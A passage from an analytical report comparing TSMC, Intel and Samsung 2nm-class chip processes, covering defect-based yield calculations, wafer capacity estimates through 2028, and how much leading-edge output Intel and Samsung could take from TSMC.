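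The speed and power figures compare each process only with an earlier one from the same company. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* reports a larger speed gain for 18A at 1.1 volts than at 0.75 volts. To rank the three companies, TechInsights started from TSMC's 16nm and Samsung's 14nm processes and added every improvement announced since. It expected 18A to be the fastest and N2 to use less power than SF2. This ranking is weak evidence because any exaggeration in those announcements would build up over several generations.

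Chips on sale suggest that 18A is slower than TechInsights expected. Intel's Arrow Lake processors, made on TSMC's N3, run at up to 5.7 gigahertz, while Panther Lake, made on 18A, reaches 5.1 gigahertz with roughly the same processor core. HWCooling's *Intel reportedly solves the yield issues of its 1.8nm process* attributes nearly all of that gap to 18A and expects 18A-P to narrow it. Tighter power limits may explain some of the difference, since Panther Lake is a laptop chip and the fastest Arrow Lake models are for desktops.

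#### Which chips suit each process

Intel's 18A process best suits PC and server processors, because Intel developed it for them and designers can build them from several small dies. It is also a reasonable choice for chips with a lot of on-chip memory, since its memory is as dense as that of TSMC's N2. Samsung's SF2 best suits phone processors, because they are small and Samsung already makes them with it.

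Neither process suits the largest accelerator dies yet. Suppose a 100-square-millimetre N2 die is half logic and half memory. On 18A the logic would need about 66 square millimetres instead of 50, and the whole die about 116. A phone or laptop chip can grow by that much at some extra cost, but the designer of a die that already fills the largest area a lithography machine can print would have to remove circuits or split the die in two.

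According to TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison*, the first chips of the 2nm generation are not for AI data centres. Some parts of an AI accelerator are easier to move away from TSMC because they gain little from denser transistors. One example is the input/output die, which Nvidia reportedly plans to have Intel make.

### How die size and defects determine yield

When flaws fall at random, the yield of a die of A square centimetres, with D fatal flaws per square centimetre, is

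Y = e^(−A × D)

| Flaws per cm² | 1 cm² die | 4 cm² die | 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 45% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 45% |

Doubling a die's area lowers its yield as much as doubling the defect density. In practice defects often cluster, so more dies are free of defects than a formula that assumes random scatter predicts, especially when the dies are large.

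New processes start with small dies for this reason. At 0.4 flaws per square centimetre, a wafer gives about 429 working dies of 1 square centimetre, but only two or three of 8 square centimetres. The foundry can sell the small chips while it fixes the process. Small dies also help engineers find the cause of a problem, because they can locate flaws on the wafer more precisely by testing 640 small dies than 65 large ones. Once the flaw density has dropped to 0.1 per square centimetre, the same wafer gives about 29 of the large dies.

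The formula can also show that a reported yield is unlikely. In December 2024, after an early report of a 10% yield for 18A, AleksandarK calculated yields from a density of 0.4 defects per square centimetre in *Intel 18A Yields Are Actually Okay, And The Math Checks Out*. At that density, a die would have a 10% yield if it measured about 580 square millimetres, more than five times the size of Panther Lake's processor die. A 10% yield on the smaller die would therefore need some cause other than random defects, such as chips that work but run too slowly to sell.

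#### Switching off faulty parts

An AI accelerator consists mostly of identical blocks, so its designer can sell many damaged dies with a few blocks switched off.

Suppose that 64 identical blocks cover 80% of an 800-square-millimetre die, and that the designer allows up to six faulty blocks. The other 20% of the die must have no flaws. At 0.4 flaws per square centimetre, that 20% has no flaws on 53% of dies, and almost 99% of dies have no more than six faulty blocks. The yield is therefore about 52%, compared with 4% if every block had to work. At 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, allowing six faulty blocks raises the yield from 45% to 85%.

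These numbers are illustrative, and a real chip may have less repeated area or allow fewer faulty blocks. Switching off faulty blocks also reduces performance somewhat. But it explains how TSMC could sell very large accelerators before a process was fully mature, and it makes large dies on 18A or SF2 less impractical than the simple formula implies.

#### TSMC's own yields

TSMC does not publish yields either. Taiwan News reported that the Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, put N2's yield at nearly 70% during pilot production in 2025. Borecraft cites outside coverage from around January 2026 that put it between the mid-60s and the mid-70s. Neither source gives a die size, but for a 100-square-millimetre die, yields of 65% to 75% would mean 0.43 to 0.29 flaws per square centimetre, close to the limit of 0.40 that Intel gave for 18A in September 2024.

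N2's yield has probably improved since. TSMC said at its 2026 technology symposium that the yield was rising faster than N3's had at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Zheng reports that C.C. Wei called the yield good in October. TSMC is starting N2 production at five plants within a year and runs them with the same procedures, so it can apply a fix found in one plant to several others.

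TechSpot gives a normal range of 0.1 to 0.2 flaws per square centimetre for a mature process. N3 has been in production for more than three years, so it should be in that range, and N2 should reach it well before the end of 2028.

The defect density of 18A is less clear. TechSpot relays a claim that it is already near 0.1 defects per square centimetre. According to TechNews' *AMD Placing Orders Too?* (2026), the bank KeyBanc put 18A's yield at 85% in July, which would mean a density of about 0.16 for a die of 100 square millimetres. But KeyBanc said in the same note that Intel had foundry orders from AMD, Nvidia and OpenAI, four months before Lip-Bu Tan announced the "first customer" for 18A. Tan put the yield at 70% in November, probably by a stricter measure.

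TechInsights puts the yield of Samsung's SF2 process at 50% to 60%, in line with Korean press reports. For a phone chip of 150 square millimetres, that implies 0.34 to 0.46 defects per square centimetre. A fair range for both Samsung and Intel in 2028 is therefore 0.2 defects per square centimetre if their progress continues and 0.4 if it stalls.

### How many wafers each company can start

#### TSMC

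TSMC started nearly 150,000 N3 wafers a month in the first half of 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) relays a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC could reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter, two to three months earlier than expected. In March, the research firm IDC had given a target of 165,000, according to Zeng's *Foundry 2.0* (2026). Global Semi Research estimates 200,000 in 2026 and 250,000 in 2027, with half of the increase coming from a converted older plant and half from a new one.

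TSMC started 50,000 to 60,000 N2 wafers a month in the first half of 2026. N2 brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Scales 2nm Capacity as Samsung Wins Major AI Chip Deal* (2026), partly because a wafer spends about three months in the plant before TSMC can sell it. Estimates for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 100,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware derived the lower estimate from TSMC's statement that N2's first-year output would be 45% higher than N3's, which had reached about 60,000 a month by the end of 2023.

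TSMC plans to expand N2 capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. At that rate, capacity would grow from 100,000 to about 290,000 in two years. SemiWiki cites lower industry estimates of around 200,000 by 2028. According to TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026), combined N2 and N3 capacity should exceed 400,000 that year.

#### Intel

BlueFin Research Partners, which collects information from suppliers, estimated in mid-2026 that Intel was raising 18A production to between 12,000 and 15,000 wafers a month at each of two sites, or 24,000 to 30,000 in total (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*). That total is about a tenth of the N3 and N2 wafers TSMC expected to start each month by the end of the year.

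Naga Chandrasekaran, who runs Intel's manufacturing, told CNBC that the company's Fab 52 in Arizona could start more than 10,000 wafers a week, or roughly 40,000 a month. But Intel was leaving part of that capacity idle because it did not expect standard yields until early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (2026).

A second Arizona plant, Fab 62, should be ready around 2028, but Intel has not said which process it will run. The other 18A site, in Oregon, is also where Intel develops 14A, so 18A production there may shrink. The first Ohio plant is due to open in 2030 or 2031. A 35% federal tax credit covers only plants begun before the end of 2026, which gives Intel a reason to start more by then, but those would also open too late to affect supply in 2028.

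#### Samsung

SemiWiki's *163% Production Surge and Major Clients Help Samsung Challenge TSMC*, a forum copy of a Korean article, cites a Counterpoint Research forecast that Samsung's 2nm capacity would grow from 8,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 21,000 by the end of 2026. Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, was not producing by early December, so nearly all of that capacity would have to be in Korea.

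Samsung first planned 20,000 wafers a month at Taylor and later raised the figure to 50,000, according to SamMobile (2025). TrendForce's *Samsung Taylor Fab Reportedly Fully Booked for 2nm by Tesla, Broadcom, Arm* (2026) also gives 50,000 as the plant's initial capacity. Samsung will probably reach that number gradually, because each machine has to pass its tests first and running a full plant at a low yield would lose money.

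#### The three side by side

The figures for 2026 come from the estimates above. For 2027 and 2028, Intel's lower figure counts only Fab 52. Its upper figure adds 15,000 wafers in Oregon and, in 2028, another 20,000 in Fab 62. Taylor's range for 2028 runs from Samsung's first plan to its current one, and the range for 2027 is based on only a few months of production.

| Wafer starts a month | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
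|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3 | 180,000 to 200,000 | 200,000 to 250,000 | 200,000 to 250,000 |
| TSMC N2 family | 90,000 to 100,000 | 140,000 to 170,000 | 200,000 to 290,000 |
| Intel 18A family | 24,000 to 30,000 | 40,000 to 55,000 | 40,000 to 75,000 |
| Samsung 2nm, Korea | 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Samsung 2nm, Taylor | None | 5,000 to 20,000 | 20,000 to 50,000 |

The 2028 range for N3 leaves out the plants that TSMC plans to open that year, so it may be too low. TSMC would add at least 100,000 wafers a month between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, more than Intel and Samsung would add combined unless they reached the top of their ranges.

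### What Intel and Samsung need for themselves

Outside customers can get only the wafers that Intel and Samsung don't need for their own products. TechSpot reports that 30,000 wafers a month was enough for Intel's internal needs. Tan contradicted this in July when he told analysts that demand for Intel's products "continues to outpace our growing supply" (Kovar, 2026, *Intel CEO*). Intel expected to remain short of chips through the fourth quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel says supply, not demand, is its ceiling*). The shortage was worst for chips made on Intel 3, but Intel had also sold out of one of its 18A laptop chips.

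Intel will need more wafers as its next server and PC processors move to 18A-P in 2027, though weak PC sales will offset some of the increase. If its needs rise from 24,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to a range of 35,000 to 50,000 in 2028, Intel would have 5,000 to 25,000 a month left for other companies. The lower figure assumes the smaller plant capacity, 40,000 wafers a month, and the smaller need, 35,000. If Intel had that capacity but needed 50,000, it would have none to spare, apart from any it had promised to customers.

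Samsung might use 10,000 to 15,000 of the 21,000 wafers a month in Korea for its own phone processors, which would leave 6,000 to 11,000 for other companies. At a 55% yield, Samsung's share would be enough for about 27 million to 41 million processors a year. Samsung has not announced a product of its own for Taylor, so all 20,000 to 50,000 wafers there could go to customers.

### From wafers to working chips

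A wafer at Intel or Samsung yields fewer working chips than one at TSMC, because the same design takes up more area and more of the dies are likely to fail. The larger area also makes each die more likely to have a flaw.

A chip that needs 100 square millimetres at TSMC might need 110 at Intel or Samsung. That figure assumes a mix of N3 and N2 designs, because designs moved from N3 grow less than those moved from N2. If TSMC has 0.15 defects per square centimetre, one of its wafers yields about 551 working chips. A rival with 0.2 defects per square centimetre would get about 465, and one with 0.4 about 373. Each Intel or Samsung wafer would therefore replace 68% to 84% of a TSMC wafer.

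For a chip four times that size, the same defect densities give yields of 28% to 68%. Switching off faulty blocks would raise the lower figure most, because a process with more defects has more damaged dies to save.

| End of 2028, wafers a month | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, for outside customers | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Samsung in Korea, for outside customers | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| Samsung in Taylor | 20,000 | 50,000 |
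| Total | 31,000 | 86,000 |
| Equivalent TSMC wafers, for small chips | 21,000 | 72,000 |
| TSMC's N3 and N2 starts | 540,000 | 400,000 |
| Share that the two could replace | 4% | 18% |

The low case assumes poor yields and slow construction at Intel and Samsung and fast growth at TSMC, and the high case assumes the opposite. Both cases are unlikely. With every figure at its midpoint, the two companies could replace between 9% and 10% of TSMC's leading-edge output. If customers used the same wafers only for large dies of 400 square millimetres, the range from the low case to the high case would drop to between 2% and 15%.

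Samsung's unopened fab in Taylor, Texas, accounts for more than half of the potential replacement wafers in both cases, so the estimate is more sensitive to what happens there than to what Intel does with 18A.

### How many designs could be ready by 2028

A customer needs a finished design before it can use a foundry's capacity. By Wei's figures, a company that chose a new foundry in January 2026 would reach full volume between 2029 and 2031. In 2028, therefore, Intel and Samsung can fill their lines only with projects that started earlier or that need little volume.

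Tesla's AI5 is the largest such project. Nam reported in July 2026 that Samsung's version had taped out, and Tesla expects volume production about a year later. If other chips take as long, one planned for volume production in mid-2028 has to tape out at Samsung by mid-2027. Counterpoint Research's *The Key Process of Samsung Foundry's Future* (2025) estimated that AI5 and AI6 together could need more than 100,000 wafers a year, or over 8,000 a month, about half of the 16,000 a month that Tesla has reportedly reserved. AI6 is unlikely to add much before 2029.

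Apple's reported order for Mac processors could take another 5,000 to 7,000 wafers a month at Intel, if the order exists and Apple keeps to the schedule given by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo. The remaining candidates are smaller or less certain, and together they might need up to 10,000 wafers a month. They include a Qualcomm phone chip, Broadcom's wireless chips, part of Nvidia's Feynman, and designs from Faraday and Socionext. According to TrendForce, the Korean newspaper SEDaily reported in July that Anthropic had signed a memorandum with Samsung on 2nm AI chips. This would be Anthropic's first chip design, so the company is unlikely to need large numbers by 2028.

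If only AI5 goes ahead, at 8,000 wafers a month and with a poor yield, it would replace about 2,000 TSMC wafers a month, or less than 1% of TSMC's N3 and N2 output. If Tesla uses all 16,000, Apple and the others take their full amounts, and yields are good, the total would be 33,000 wafers a month, which would replace about 25,000 of TSMC's, or 6% of the same output.

The main dies of the largest accelerators will almost certainly stay at TSMC through 2028. TrendForce, citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Nvidia plans to use TSMC's A16 process for Feynman. OpenAI's second chip may use it too. Designers made such choices when they were already short of wafers, which suggests they would rather wait for TSMC than move their most important dies.

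Intel and Samsung could fill the lines they have open in 2028 with newly ported designs over the following two or three years. But TSMC will also have expanded by then, so the same number of wafers would replace a smaller share of its output.

### How phone and PC chips could free wafers for AI

Intel and Samsung can ease the shortage of AI accelerators by making phone and PC chips that would otherwise use TSMC's N3 process. TSMC can then give the freed wafers to Nvidia or Broadcom, which do not have to port their accelerators to another process. Phone and PC chips are also small enough for a newer process to make at a reasonable yield.

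SemiAnalysis estimated that phone chips would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If a quarter of those wafers went to AI instead, TSMC could make about 1.5 million more of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, or about 14 from each wafer. A wafer produces far fewer TPUs than small chips because each TPU uses much more silicon.

Apple may order processors from Intel, and Kuo expected the order to be 15 million to 20 million a year. TSMC would need 45,000 to 60,000 N3 wafers a year to make that many, assuming dies of 150 square millimetres and 0.15 defects per square centimetre. If Intel made them, TSMC could use those wafers for roughly 600,000 to 800,000 TPUs instead. The 6% of TSMC's output that Intel and Samsung could replace in 2028 already includes these wafers.

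Several conditions limit the benefit. Apple may have planned to make those processors on N2 by 2027. The move would then free N2 wafers, which can't be used for an accelerator designed for N3. SemiAnalysis points out that each extra accelerator also needs packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and memory was very scarce in 2026. TSMC might also give the freed wafers to another phone maker, though its recent priorities make this unlikely.

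Moving chips off TSMC's older 5nm-class process can also help, by freeing lines that TSMC can convert to N3. N3 uses 85% to 90% of the same machines, according to Tom's Hardware, and TSMC has been converting some of its 5nm lines. Samsung's 4nm process would be the natural alternative for the displaced chips, but Samsung's 4nm lines were almost full by late 2026.

Weak phone sales could also free TSMC wafers without any customer changing foundry. In March, phone makers were still ordering for slight growth for the year, but SemiAnalysis saw signs of a decline of just over 10%, as expensive memory raised phone prices. A 10% cut would free about 44,000 N3 wafers, nearly as many as Apple's whole Mac order, within months instead of years.

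### Testing Deutsche Bank's forecast

Deutsche Bank expected TSMC's share of advanced foundry work to fall from 95% to 90%, but neither a date for the forecast nor its definition of "advanced" is public. If the term means N3, N2 and the rivals' 2nm-class processes, TSMC's share at the end of 2026 was probably higher than 95%. Samsung's 6,000 to 11,000 wafers a month for outside customers would be 2% to 4% of the total, and Intel was making almost none for others. The bank's figures may be lower because they include Samsung's busier 4nm lines.

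TSMC's share is unlikely to fall to 90% by 2028. For that to happen, its rivals would have to sell one wafer for every nine of TSMC's, or between 44,000 and 60,000 a month at the end of 2028. Intel and Samsung might have enough capacity, since they could offer 31,000 to 86,000 wafers a month. But the designs likely to be ready in 2028 would use only 8,000 to 33,000, which would leave TSMC with between 92% and 99%.

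The forecast is more plausible for around 2030, when designs that companies began porting in 2026 and 2027 should be in production. But the target rises as TSMC grows. If TSMC's leading-edge capacity grew by another 15% a year after 2028, Intel and Samsung would need 59,000 to 79,000 wafers a month by the end of 2030. They could reach that if Taylor runs at its full capacity of 50,000 and Intel equips Fab 62 for outside customers. The second Taylor plant would only just be starting to add capacity by then.

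Analysts usually measure market share by revenue, and Intel and Samsung would have to sell more wafers to reach 10% by that measure. If they charged a third less than TSMC per wafer, as Samsung reportedly did in 2025, they would need to sell 67,000 to 90,000 wafers a month to reach that share at TSMC's 2028 size. That would require most or all of their capacity in the high case, so by revenue the bank's forecast looks optimistic for any date before 2030.
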